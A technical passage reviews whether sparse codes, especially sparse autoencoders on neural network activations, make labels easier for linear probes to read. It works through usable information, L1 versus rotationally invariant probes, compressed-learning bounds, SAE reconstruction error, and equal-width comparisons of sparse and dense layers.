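Here $X$ is the predictor's input, $f[X](Y)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label, and $\varnothing$ means it receives no input. *Usable information* is how much better the best permitted predictor does with the input than without it. This equals mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and $R^2$ times the label's variance when $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance.

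Processing can raise usable information. Suppose a layer has two units, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label records whether the units differ. The activation determines the label, so it carries one full bit of information about the label. But no straight line separates $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the best logistic probe outputs a probability of one half for every input, so the information usable by this probe is zero. Recoding the layer with four units, one for each combination, makes exactly one unit active on any input. A linear probe on this sparse code can recover the full bit.

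The improvement here comes from the non-linear step and the room that two additional units gave it, not from sparsity. Multiplying by $M$ turns each of the four codes into a column of $M$, in which every entry is $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The result is completely dense, and a linear probe still recovers the whole bit.

Xu and colleagues present usable information as an exception to the data-processing inequality because computation can create it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, holds that the inequality is not violated, because a function of the input only makes existing information more usable. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which is what a probe's score tracks. An SAE's code therefore contains no information that the dense activations lack, but a probe may still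 do better on the code.

### Aligned axes without less background

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the set, which a researcher would need unlimited examples to find. With few examples, a representation's arrangement can matter even when it differs from another representation only by a rotation.

Ng calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all its inputs, in both training and testing, never changes its predictions. His examples include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks that start from random, symmetrically distributed weights. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty is not rotationally invariant, and neither are decision trees that split on one unit at a time or most methods that select units, including k-sparse probes.

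Ng proves that for every rotationally invariant method there is a problem with a single relevant unit on which the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the total number of units. This is because such a method performs equally well whichever direction determines the label, so it gains nothing when that direction is one of the axes. A method that favors the axes has far fewer directions to choose among, which is why the number of examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of units.

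Ng generated normally distributed inputs with up to 1,000 units, only one of them relevant, and trained classifiers on 100 examples, using held-out data to set the strength of the penalty. With the L1 penalty, the error stayed very low even at 1,000 units. With the L2 penalty, it climbed toward 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing. The L1 penalty also did clearly better when three units were relevant, and when each unit was half as relevant as the one before.

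The number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only logarithmically with the width of the code. Widening the code from 4,096 units to 65,536 raises the logarithm by a third, while the number of examples a rotationally invariant method needs could grow sixteenfold in the worst case. If an SAE captures a label in one unit, an L1 probe on the wide code may need many fewer examples than any probe on the activation.

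But Ng's inputs were dense, with every unit non-zero on practically every input. The L1 probe succeeded because the label aligned with an axis, so few *weights* had to be non-zero. The gain didn't depend on sparse activity or on removing any background. In the toy layer, $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ contains exactly as much of the background direction as $h$ does. The code only moves the background component to its own unit, which a selective probe can ignore.

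The gain described in the worked background example, by contrast, came from silencing background units, and it went to a simple probe that used every unit. The two kinds of gain go to different probes:

| Change to the representation | L2 or ridge probe, few examples | L1 or k-sparse probe, few examples | Unpenalized probe, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rotation that puts the label on one axis | None | Large | None |
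| Removal of independent background, signal intact | Large | Smaller | Almost none |

A random rotation of the finished code would therefore separate them, because it would destroy the alignment but leave a ridge probe's predictions unchanged. If the ridge probe did better on the code than on the dense activation, that advantage would survive the rotation, so it would have to come from something other than the choice of axes.

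Alignment helps someone who has few labels or wants to know which unit tracks a concept. Doubters can accept this and still call it rearrangement. They dispute the further claim that the sparse code makes the label and the background more separable than they were before.

### Learning from compressed data

According to the overlap argument, superposition compresses a long sparse list of concept amounts into a short dense activation, and some boundaries that were straight in the list are no longer straight in the activation. A 2009 theorem by Calderbank, Jafarpour and Schapire seems to contradict this. They showed that a linear classifier on compressed data does nearly as well as the best linear classifier on the sparse original, without first recovering the original.

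Li, in *Learning in Compressed Spaces*, sets out the theorem and its proof. The true data are lists of length $m$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries and total length at most $R$. A matrix $W$ compresses each list $z$ to $Wz$, and $W$ changes the squared length of any list with up to $2k$ non-zero entries by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. This is the restricted isometry property again, with its size stated. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on either side, trains on $n$ compressed examples. Its expected hinge loss $H$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

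$$H(\text{compressed}) \le H(w^*) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\|w^*\|^2\Big(R^2\varepsilon + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)}\right),$$

where $w^*$ is the best classifier on the original lists. The hinge loss is zero for an input that clears the boundary by the full margin and grows with the shortfall. A classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of 1.

The proof has three steps. First, the inner product of two sparse vectors depends only on their lengths and the length of their difference, so a matrix that nearly preserves these lengths also nearly preserves the inner product. Second, the weight vector of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of its training examples, so compression also nearly preserves its inner products with new inputs. Third, compressing that weight vector gives a classifier for the compressed data that is almost as good as the original, and training on the compressed data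 finds a classifier at least about as good as the compressed one.

In the overlap argument, $z$ holds the true concept amounts and $Wz$ is the activation. A linear probe on the dense activation should then do almost as well as a probe on the perfect sparse code, which no SAE is guaranteed to find. If that were true for every label, sparse coding would have little left to recover.

This argument doesn't hold for every label, because the bound depends on the margin. Suppose that 100 concepts are fully active on each input, so $R^2 = 100$, and the label records whether one particular concept is present. The score must rise from $-1$ to $1$ when that concept's amount goes from 0 to 1, which takes a weight of 2, so $\|w^*\|^2 = 4$. Even with unlimited examples, the bound improves on zero weights only if $400\,\varepsilon$ is below 1 (setting the unknown constant to 1), or $\varepsilon$ is below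 0.0025. With $k = 100$ active concepts out of $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, in a layer of $d = 4{,}096$ units with random directions, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{k\ln(m/k)/d}$, or about 0.5. That makes $400\,\varepsilon$ about 200, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The bound is more useful when few concepts are active at once, or when many active concepts change with the label, since many small weights can then produce the same margin with a shorter weight vector.

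When two units represent three concepts, whether a linear probe can detect concept 1 without error depends on how many concepts can be active at once. If only one is active at a time, the first coordinate of the activation is positive for concept 1 and negative for the other two, so the probe can always tell whether concept 1 is active. If two can be active at once, no straight boundary separates the cases with concept 1 from those without it. The theorem doesn't apply there because this $W$ lacks the restricted isometry property. McVay (2020) derives an upper limit on how far one can compress data and still separate the classes with a flat boundary.

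The theorem and the overlap argument are consistent, since compression preserves straight boundaries with a wide margin relative to the length of the data and can destroy narrow ones. A probe can still succeed where the theorem guarantees nothing, because the theorem allows for the worst combination of concepts. Under the same conditions, the average-case calculation for random directions put a single probe's error below one in a thousand. For an ordinary label with balanced classes, the doubters have the stronger argument, though more because of the average case than the theorem. The other side's case is strongest for rare labels and for layers whose concept directions overlap more than random ones.

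Compression can even be an advantage when examples are few. Maillard and Munos (2009), in *Compressed Least-Squares Regression*, study least-squares regression after a random projection, and their bounds do not require sparse data. In Li's summary, with $n$ examples and $m$ units, the bound on ordinary least squares has an estimation error that grows as $m \log n / n$. After projection to about $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions, the error falls as $\log n/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of $m$, provided the best predictor's weights and the inputs' lengths do not grow much with $m$. The projection has the better bound whenever $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 examples. By this comparison, an unpenalized probe on a sparse code of 16,000 units has a worse bound than one fitted after projection. A penalty would narrow the gap, and because these are upper bounds, they are a better guide to risk than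 to typical results.

### Equal error, different losses

So far the code has kept everything. Real SAEs reconstruct the activation only approximately, and the linear decoder makes it easy to see what a probe stands to lose. Write $h = \hat h + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. The score of any linear probe on the activation splits into

$$w \cdot h = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top w)\cdot z + w \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + w \cdot e.$$

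A linear probe on the code can reproduce the first two terms exactly. If the reconstruction is perfect, the probe could match any linear probe on the activation, given enough examples, and might beat it. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the probe can still reproduce everything except possibly $w \cdot e$. How much this hurts the probe depends on the direction of the error relative to the label, but SAE training controls only the error's size.

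*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* makes this exact with a two-dimensional example. Two inputs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one active unit per input. Suppose a ridge probe with $\lambda = 0.5$ has a target of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Its prediction for the first input is 0.5 when it is fit to the original activations or the second SAE's reconstructions, but about 0.69 when it is fit to the first SAE's. If the target is 1 for the second input and 0 for the first, the first SAE preserves the prediction for the second input and the second SAE changes it. The two SAEs therefore preserve different readouts, but they can't be distinguished by their error or L0.

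(Nothing is lost for good here. Both reconstructions are invertible rescalings of the original, so an unpenalized probe would make the same predictions from all three. The example concerns penalized probes, which are the ones that researchers mostly use.)

The paper then replaces sparsity with a simpler limit on the number of directions the reconstruction may use, and compares what it costs to drop each one. Under squared error, the cost of dropping a direction is its variance, $\sigma^2$. The cost to a ridge probe, averaged over all possible targets, is

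$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2,$$

which levels off at 1. With $n\lambda = 1$, a direction with $\sigma^2 = 100$ costs 100 under squared error, and one with $\sigma^2 = 1$ costs 1. For the ridge probe the two costs are 0.98 and 0.25. Squared error thus treats the large direction as a hundred times as important, while for an average readout it is about four times as important. In this simplified setting both measures still keep the largest directions first. A real SAE has more freedom, because it chooses different directions for different inputs.

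The modified SAE in the same paper uses that freedom. Its training loss adds a term for how much ridge probes on the activation disagree with ridge probes on the reconstruction, summed over randomly drawn targets, so it needs no labels. The main test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 16,384 SAE units and a target L0 of 32. Three modified SAEs and three standard ones were trained in matched pairs on 100 million tokens each. The modified ones had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less readout distortion on held-out activations, with slightly better reconstruction and about the same L0. A standard SAE therefore damages readouts more than its size and sparsity require, although the improvement was modest and varied across targets. The modified SAE did clearly better on 67 to 69 percent of the random targets and clearly worse on 9 to 10 percent. A heavier weight on the new term cut the distortion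 by about 24 percent but raised reconstruction error by 7 percent.

Preserving readouts did not make concepts easier to find in a few units. On one matched pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, the paper trained probes for 113 labeled tasks. When restricted to five units, the probes did slightly worse on the modified SAE, by 0.004 in AUC (95 percent interval 0.001 to 0.007). With the full code, the difference was close to zero. The five-unit difference is tiny, and one pair of SAEs is weak evidence about SAEs in general, but the result fits the distinction between the two kinds of gain. Training can make a code preserve more for a probe that uses every unit without lining up its axes better with labels.

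Squared error also affects which axes the SAE learns. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies a network's last step, which multiplies some directions of the activation by larger factors than others to produce the output scores. If the factors for two directions are 100 and 1, errors of equal size before scaling add 10,000 times as much squared error in the first direction as in the second. The scaling is reversible, so the scaled and unscaled data contain the same information. Xiao and Wilson generated artificial data from known sparse directions, applied such a scaling, and measured how closely an SAE's dictionary matched the true directions, with 1 as a perfect match. The SAE scored 0.506 when trained on the scaled data and 0.913 when trained on the unscaled data. When they generated the sparse directions in the scaled space instead, the scaled data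 gave the higher score, 0.836 compared with 0.482.

This result is a problem for the case that a sparse code separates signal from background, because the separation depends on the scale on which the network's concepts are sparse, and nobody knows that scale for a real network. An SAE always produces a sparse rearrangement, but it may be the wrong one, and an invertible change, which adds and removes no information, can determine which one it produces.

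### What SAEs fail to rebuild

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) measured how much published SAEs miss on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, with about 60 active units per token, the unexplained share of the activations' variance follows a curve that falls as the SAE gets wider and levels off at 18.6 percent. By that curve, an SAE with about 16,000 units leaves roughly 31 percent unexplained, and one with a million leaves 22 percent. The 18.6 percent limit is an extrapolation, but the unexplained share was still well above zero for the largest SAEs they studied.

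Much of this error can be predicted from the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. It typically explained about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. They take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large linear subspaces. The Gemma reconstructions were also about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage alone does not seem to explain the result. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a value close to 1.

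This part of the error matters most for probing. A linear probe on the dense activation can read those subspaces directly, while a probe on the reconstruction has much less access to them. If a label lies mostly within them, the dense probe should do better, however many training examples the other probe gets. For a label that lies elsewhere, the probe on the reconstruction loses nothing and may even benefit from the removal of background. Engels and colleagues did not train probes for labels on the error, so their results show how large the error is but not how many labels it affects. They did find that the error affects the network's own predictions. Adding either the linear or the non-linear part back to the reconstruction restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

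As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a network's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them harmed its predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Later work found that this effect disappears if the random change is along the difference between two real activations. The network is more sensitive to changes in directions in which its activations vary, and SAE errors lie in such directions. This weakens the claim that SAE errors are especially harmful, but suggests that they are not just noise.

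A wider dictionary reduces the linear part of the error. In the middle layers, the non-linear part, which neither the SAE nor a linear map from the activation can account for, stayed roughly constant as the width grew from about 16,000 units to a million. It was around 12 percent of the activations' variance in the Gemma layer above. Engels and colleagues also tested a better encoder by keeping the dictionary fixed and searching for a good code for each input separately, as in compressed sensing. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the non-linear part. The non-linear part did shrink when the SAE could use more active units per token, so at those layers a less sparse code recovered some of what a wider dictionary did not.

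## Does sparsity help when the number of units stays the same?

The extra units in an SAE's code would let a linear probe separate many more labels even if the code were not sparse. So a wide sparse code beating a narrower dense activation is not evidence that sparsity helps. To show that sparsity helps, the sparse code has to beat a dense code of the same width.

### What extra units do on their own

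In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labelings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. With $n$ points and a yes/no label for each, there are $2^n$ possible labelings. Suppose the points lie in $d$ dimensions and in general position, which means no three on a line in two dimensions, no four on a plane in three, and so on. The number of labelings that some linear classifier gets entirely right is then

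$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every labeling of the first $n$ points that a boundary can produce can be extended to the new point with at least one label. Both labels are possible if a boundary producing that labeling can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point removes one dimension, so both labels are possible for $C(n, d-1)$ of the labelings. Hence $C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

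In the layer with two units, each 0 or 1, the four possible activations are the corners of a square, and the formula gives 14 of the 16 labelings. A linear probe cannot produce the other two, "the units differ" and "the units match". If the layer gains a third unit that is 1 only when both of the others are 1, the four points no longer lie in one plane, and the formula gives all 16. A probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a cut-off at one half then detects whether the first two units differ. The third unit has to be a non-linear function of the others, because a weighted sum of them would leave the four points in a plane and the count at 14.

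The share of labelings that work equals the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. For 20 inputs it rises quickly with the number of units:

| Units | Share of labelings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 14 | 99% |
| 19 or more | 100% |

A layer of five units can fit very few of the possible labelings of 20 inputs, while a code four times as wide can fit all of them. Most of these labelings are meaningless, so a perfect fit on the training set doesn't show how well the code will work on new inputs, and the wider code may even do worse on those. But some of the newly separable labelings may matter to the researcher, as in the case of the two units that differ.

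Cover's formula doesn't depend on how many units are zero. The count it gives is highest for points in general position, so a sparse code can at best match a well-spread dense code of the same width. It can do worse if it keeps only its largest unit and records it as on or off, because two inputs that turn on the same unit then have identical codes and no probe can separate them. Any benefit of sparsity at equal width must therefore come from something other than Cover's count, such as how the code treats noise or how well a probe generalizes from it.

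### Random expansion followed by sparsification

The theory of the fly's sense of smell treats width and sparsity as separate quantities. In *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Christopher Tosh study a code made by multiplying a $d$-dimensional input by a random matrix with $m$ rows, then setting the $k$ largest results to 1 and the rest to 0. They ask whether a linear function of this code can approximate any reasonably smooth function of the input.

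It can, and the construction is simple. If the inputs and the random directions all have length 1, the active units are the $k$ whose directions lie closest to the input. Each unit therefore responds only to a small region of inputs. Give each unit a weight equal to the target's average value over its region, and predict by averaging the weights of the active units. If the target changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the error cannot exceed $\lambda$ times the width of the regions. With high probability this gives

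$$\text{error} \le c_d\,\lambda\left(\frac{4k}{m}\right)^{1/(d-1)}, \qquad \text{if } k \ge c_0\left(d\log m + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $c_d$ and $c_0$ are constants. The method resembles nearest-neighbor prediction, with the random directions in place of training examples.

The bound depends on $k$ and $m$ only through the ratio $k/m$, so halving the number of active units helps as much as doubling the width, because each unit then covers a smaller region. But the exponent makes the gain tiny in all but the lowest dimensions. With $d = 50$, as in the fly, cutting the active share from 5 percent to 0.5 percent lowers the last factor only from 0.97 to 0.92. The bound can support the claim that sparsity helps before any expansion only if $c_0$ is small, because otherwise the condition on $k$ requires more active units than the $d$ available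 in a code with $m = d$.

The theorem also doesn't compare sparse codes with dense ones. Mathematicians already knew that a wide enough dense layer can approximate any continuous function. Dasgupta and Tosh show that a sparse layer can too, and that its first set of weights can be random.

They also show that a sparse code can leave most of its units unused. Suppose all the inputs lie on a circle in $d$-dimensional space, and only one unit is active at a time. Most random directions are far from the circle, so their units never fire. Only about $m^{1/(d-1)}$ of the $m$ units ever fire, which in five dimensions is about 32 out of a million, ignoring constants. If each unit instead has its own threshold, set so that it fires on a fraction $k/m$ of inputs, every unit gets used, and the required width depends on the dimension of the data rather than that of the surrounding space. Drawing the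 random directions from roughly the same distribution as the data also gives much better bounds.

### Noise in a random sparse code

In *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (2014), Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky studied expansion when the same stimulus produces a slightly different input each time. They found that expansion through random connections amplifies this noise, and does so more as the code gets sparser.

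A small calculation shows why. Take two noisy readings of one stimulus that correlate at 0.9. The squared distance between them is then 10 percent of the distance between readings of two unrelated stimuli. Pass both through random, normally distributed weights, and turn each unit on if its total exceeds a threshold. For on/off codes, the squared distance is the number of units that differ, and the noise grows as follows:

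| Representation | Distance between readings of one stimulus, relative to unrelated stimuli |
|---|---|
| Input | 10% |
| Code with half the units on | 29% |
| Code with 10% of the units on | 35% |
| Code with 1% of the units on | 46% |

In a very sparse code the threshold lies far in the tail of the normal distribution, so most active units are only just above it. A little noise pushes many of them below the threshold and some inactive units above it. In the last row, about 54 percent of the units active for the first reading are also active for the second. These figures don't depend on the number of units, so a wider code has the same problem.

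The result reverses when the connections match the stimuli. If each unit's weights match one stimulus, its input is far above threshold for that stimulus and far below it for others, so moderate noise rarely changes whether the unit fires. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* summarizes Babadi and Sompolinsky's finding that sparseness and expansion together reduce noise significantly and make classification reliable if the connections follow the way the stimuli are organized. The noise argument for sparse codes likewise depends on the dictionary fitting the data.

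Other models of neural circuits give mixed evidence. *Sensorimotor transformation via sparse coding* simulated visually guided wrist movements and found that a network learned the task better with sparse coding than with dense coding, while firing used the same amount of metabolic energy in both. The sparse network also fit its training data closely without losing accuracy on new data. The paper attributes the benefit of sparse coding, which was greatest at an intermediate level of sparsity, to less correlated activity among the units.

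In a model of the cerebellum, by contrast, sparser activity could not explain why some networks learned faster than others. An influential theory holds that the cerebellum can better tell similar inputs apart because activity becomes sparser and spreads over many more cells. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* measured these two effects separately. Networks in which each cell received few connections learned faster than densely connected ones, but on average both kinds made activity sparser by a similar amount. When the correlations among the inputs changed, sparsening and learning speed moved in opposite directions.

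### Sparse and dense layers of equal width

Asghari and colleagues give the broadest direct comparison at equal width. Each of their networks has one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W\,\sigma(Mx),$$

where $x$ is an input with $d$ numbers, $M$ expands it to $m$ units, and $W$ computes the output. In the sparse version, $\sigma$ is the top-k rule, with at most a tenth of the units active. In the dense version it is ReLU. Both versions train $M$ and $W$ together on the labels.

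The datasets are tables of numbers and categories from OpenML, a public collection. They cover 73 classification tasks (37 with two classes and 36 with more) and 48 regression tasks, where the target is a number. Each dataset has 300 to 20,000 examples, and each input has 8 to 120 numbers. The study trained networks on three random splits of each dataset at each width and averaged their test scores, for a total of more than 160,000 training runs. It chose the number of active units using validation data. A win or loss in the classification column means a difference of more than 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, and a star marks a significant difference.

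| $m/d$ | Classification, sparse against dense: wins / ties / losses | Regression, median difference in $R^2$ | Classification with 1% of units active, median difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 / 15 / 25 | −0.038* | −3.28 (8 tasks) |
| 2 | 22 / 13 / 31 | −0.030* | 0.00 (23 tasks) |
| 4 | 27 / 9 / 35 | −0.008 | −2.42* |
| 8 | 22 / 12 / 37 | −0.014 | −2.06* |
| 16 | 24 / 12 / 35 | −0.007 | −2.00* |
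| 64 | 27 / 9 / 35 | −0.001 | −0.99* |
| 128 | 30 / 12 / 28 | −0.001 | −0.61* |
| 256 | 31 / 9 / 27 | +0.002 | −0.35* |

The first row tests sparsity without expansion. The sparse layer lost more classification tasks than it won, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.198$). It was clearly worse on regression, with 6 wins and 26 losses. This row covers only 57 of the 73 classification tasks and 32 of the 48 regression tasks, partly because a tenth of a layer with fewer than ten units is less than one unit.

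The overall classification result also differs by type of task. On tasks with two classes, the sparse layer at $m = d$ scored a median of 0.85 points lower ($p = 0.0005$). Splitting the results by type gives sixteen comparisons, of which about one should fall below 0.05 by chance, but a $p$-value this small would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On tasks with more than two classes, the sparse layer also scored about half a point lower at $m = 8d$ and $m = 16d$, though the evidence there is weaker, with $p$-values of up to 0.041.

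Sparsity alone brought no gain at equal width, and in the narrowest layers it reduced performance on some tasks, probably because so few units were active. At $m = d$, a tenth of the layer is at most 12 units, and only two for a dataset with 20 inputs. So few units can represent a class label more easily than a continuous target.

The sparse layer showed no gain over the dense one, even though the study may have favored it by tuning its number of active units, while the dense layer had nothing comparable to tune. Validation also tended to choose the least sparse option, 10 percent of units active, selecting it in about half of the classification settings and 59 to 69 percent of the regression settings. When Asghari and colleagues fixed the share at 10 percent without tuning, the sparse layer still matched the dense one on classification at every width.

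A better objection is that ReLU produces zeros too, so the comparison may be between a very sparse layer and a moderately sparse one. The study also tested GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives that almost never produce an exact zero. On classification, GELU scored up to 0.44 points below ReLU and SiLU up to 0.92 points below, and most of these differences were significant from $m = 4d$ upward. Some zeros may therefore help, but GELU and SiLU also differ from ReLU in shape, so these results can't show whether the zeros caused the difference.

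#### How sparse is too sparse

With 1 percent of the units active, the sparse layer was significantly less accurate than the dense one at every width from $4d$ up, though the gap shrank as width increased. With 3 percent active, it was significantly less accurate at $4d$, $8d$ and $16d$, by 0.33 to 0.59 points, but the difference was no longer significant at $64d$ and above. Asghari and colleagues conclude that wider layers can be sparser without losing accuracy.

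This result may depend more on the number of active units than on their proportion. One percent of a layer with $m = 4d$ is at most four units for the study's datasets, while at $m = 256d$ it is 128 units for a dataset with 50 inputs. The study acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the number of active units from that of width, because only wide layers have many active units. An SAE with 80 active units out of 16,000 is proportionally sparser than any code in the table, but it has far more active units than most of the narrow layers that lost accuracy, so we cannot infer from the table that SAEs would lose two points.

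#### When units can only be on or off

Sparse layers did have an advantage in one setting, where Asghari and colleagues trained versions whose units are either 1 or 0, so the output depends only on which units are active. On classification, the sparse and dense versions did about equally well up to $m = 8d$. From $16d$ on, the sparse version was ahead by 0.50 to 0.62 points.

The gap opened because the dense layer lost about 0.4 points at the two largest widths when its units were reduced to on and off, while the sparse layer lost nothing at any width. On regression both layers lost accuracy, but the sparse one generally lost less and was significantly better at $16d$, $64d$ and $128d$. In a sparse layer, the pattern of active units apparently holds most of the information needed for the output, and their exact values add little. This is useful for storage and speed, and it supports one part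 of the case for sparse codes, that identifying the active units is a large part of the task. But at $m = d$ the on/off sparse layer had no significant advantage on either kind of task.

#### What training on the labels changes

Unlike the frozen representation that a probe reads, the hidden layer in these networks learns from the same labels as the output, so training can move the signal onto units that will stay active. This gives their sparse codes an advantage over an SAE's, because the learned units are unlikely to miss the label altogether. Even so, the sparse codes did no better than dense codes of the same width.

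But the comparison doesn't test the best argument for sparsity, which relies on plentiful unlabeled data, because the layer learned only from labeled examples. The medians also combine small and large datasets, so they could hide a gain that appears only on the smallest ones.

One detail does bear on whether sparse codes protect against chance patterns. Asghari and colleagues report a larger gap between training and test scores for the sparse layers than for the dense ones. That is the opposite of what one would expect if sparsity reduced overfitting. Their own theory is more favorable. For a random expansion with on/off units and $n$ training examples, they prove a bound on the extra error compared with the best possible classifier:

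$$O\!\left(\Big(\frac{mk}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + O\!\left(\Big(\frac{d\log m}{m}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2(d-1)}}\right).$$

The first term accounts for the error due to limited training data. At a fixed width, it shrinks slowly as the code gets sparser, and the bound is loose. With 1,000 units and 10,000 examples, the first term is about 1.8 before any constant when 100 units are active, and still 1 when 10 are active. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither value is informative.

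The study also trained networks whose hidden layer was set without using the labels, which is closer to probing a frozen code. The rows of $M$ were either random directions or randomly chosen training inputs. Training inputs gave better sparse codes in narrow layers, by 1.64 points at $m = d$ and 0.91 at $m = 4d$. The advantage disappeared in wider layers, and from $m = 64d$ random directions were better, because the dataset ran out of distinct inputs and rows began to repeat. The early advantage fits Babadi and Sompolinsky's result that a sparse code benefits from directions that follow the structure of the data. But the study compared sparse with dense layers only when the hidden layer was trained using the labels, so it doesn't directly show whether sparsity helps frozen codes of equal width.

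### Removing a network's weights

Researchers can also make the network itself sparser instead of adding a second code on top. The most common method is pruning, which sets most of a trained network's weights to zero. Pruning keeps every unit, so the width stays the same, but it makes only the connections sparse, not necessarily the activations.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70 or 90 percent of the weights of DeiT-III, an image classifier. Pruned networks usually need further training to recover their accuracy, which also changes the units, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control. One measure works like a probe on a single unit. It is the AUC for telling a class from other images by that unit's activity, reversed if the unit is less active for the class. Zhang averaged this AUC over the 50 units that matter most for each class. The same measure applies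 to the units of an SAE trained on each network.

| Network | Network's own units | SAE units |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 0.687 |
| Further training only | 0.773 | 0.673 |
| 70% pruned, then further training | 0.791 | 0.661 |
| 90% pruned, then further training | 0.774 | not compared |

Pruning 70 percent of the weights made single units slightly more informative, raising their score by 0.018 over a control that was trained further without pruning. The pruned network still scored 0.062 below the original, because the further training alone lowered the score by 0.080. Without the control, this drop would look like an effect of sparse weights. In a second image classifier, DeiT-B, pruning instead made the network's own units less informative. SAE units became less informative after pruning in both networks.

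Zhang also looked for each class's circuit, a small set of units and attention components that can reproduce the network's decisions about that class when everything else is held at its average. Circuits contained an average of 15.0 percent of these parts in the original network and 15.6 to 15.9 percent in the pruned networks, so pruning did not concentrate decisions in fewer parts. The pruned networks' circuits had three to nine times fewer weights, but this was because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller.

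Zhang notes that small language models trained from the start with most weights fixed at zero had much smaller circuits than dense ones, with about one-sixteenth as many connections on simple tasks. Zhang hypothesizes that a network can organize its computation around sparsity during training, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that was already organized densely. If so, sparse connections might still help under the right training, but any benefit would be due as much to the training as to the zero weights.

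### Inputs that make a network sparser

Sparsity also varies from input to input within a network. A researcher could easily sort inputs by how sparse their activations are and check whether a probe does better on the sparser half, but recent work shows why the result would be unreliable.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how strongly a language model's last-layer activation is concentrated in a few units. Their main measure is the share of the activation's squared length that comes from its largest units, such as the top 10 percent. This share can rise without any unit reaching zero, so an activation that is "sparser" in this sense may have the same L0 as a less sparse one.

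One study found that harder inputs produce more concentrated activations. On 500 math problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, the absolute correlation between level and concentration was above 0.89 for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is noisy for single problems and clear only in averages. Concentration also increased when the researchers added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions without changing the questions, when a text contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The pattern was strongest in the last layer and much weaker in the middle of the network.

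Input difficulty confounds the test that compares a probe's accuracy on the denser and sparser halves of the inputs. Suppose a probe is right on 90 percent of easy inputs and 70 percent of hard ones, and sparsity has no effect on its accuracy. If 70 percent of the denser half are easy but only 30 percent of the sparser half are, the probe will be right on 84 percent of the denser half and 76 percent of the sparser half. Sparsity would appear to hurt the probe, although difficulty caused the whole eight-point gap.

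Comparing a model at different points in its training has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial facts and tracked the share of squared length in its top 5 percent of units. The share rose from about 0.275 to a peak of about 0.318 after roughly 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10 percent to above 60. By step 5,000, the share had fallen back to about 0.278, with accuracy at around 75 percent. Sparsity and accuracy therefore rose together until the peak, after which sparsity fell while accuracy held up or improved. They suggest that a network first picks out a few useful units and later spreads familiar material over many. Whether or not they are right, sparsity here changes along with learning and difficulty, so the correlation cannot show how sparsity itself affects a probe.

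### Reserving units for the signal

A model of nerve-cell activity gives a more literal case of separating signal from background. *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays* (Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang, 2026) uses recordings from brain tissue on a chip with 26,400 electrode sites. A 288-millisecond clip has about 1.3 million positions in space and time but only about 209 spikes. The model cuts each clip into 1,024 patches, 89 percent of which contain no spikes, and describes each patch with entries from a learned codebook, which has 32 entries at its first and coarsest level.

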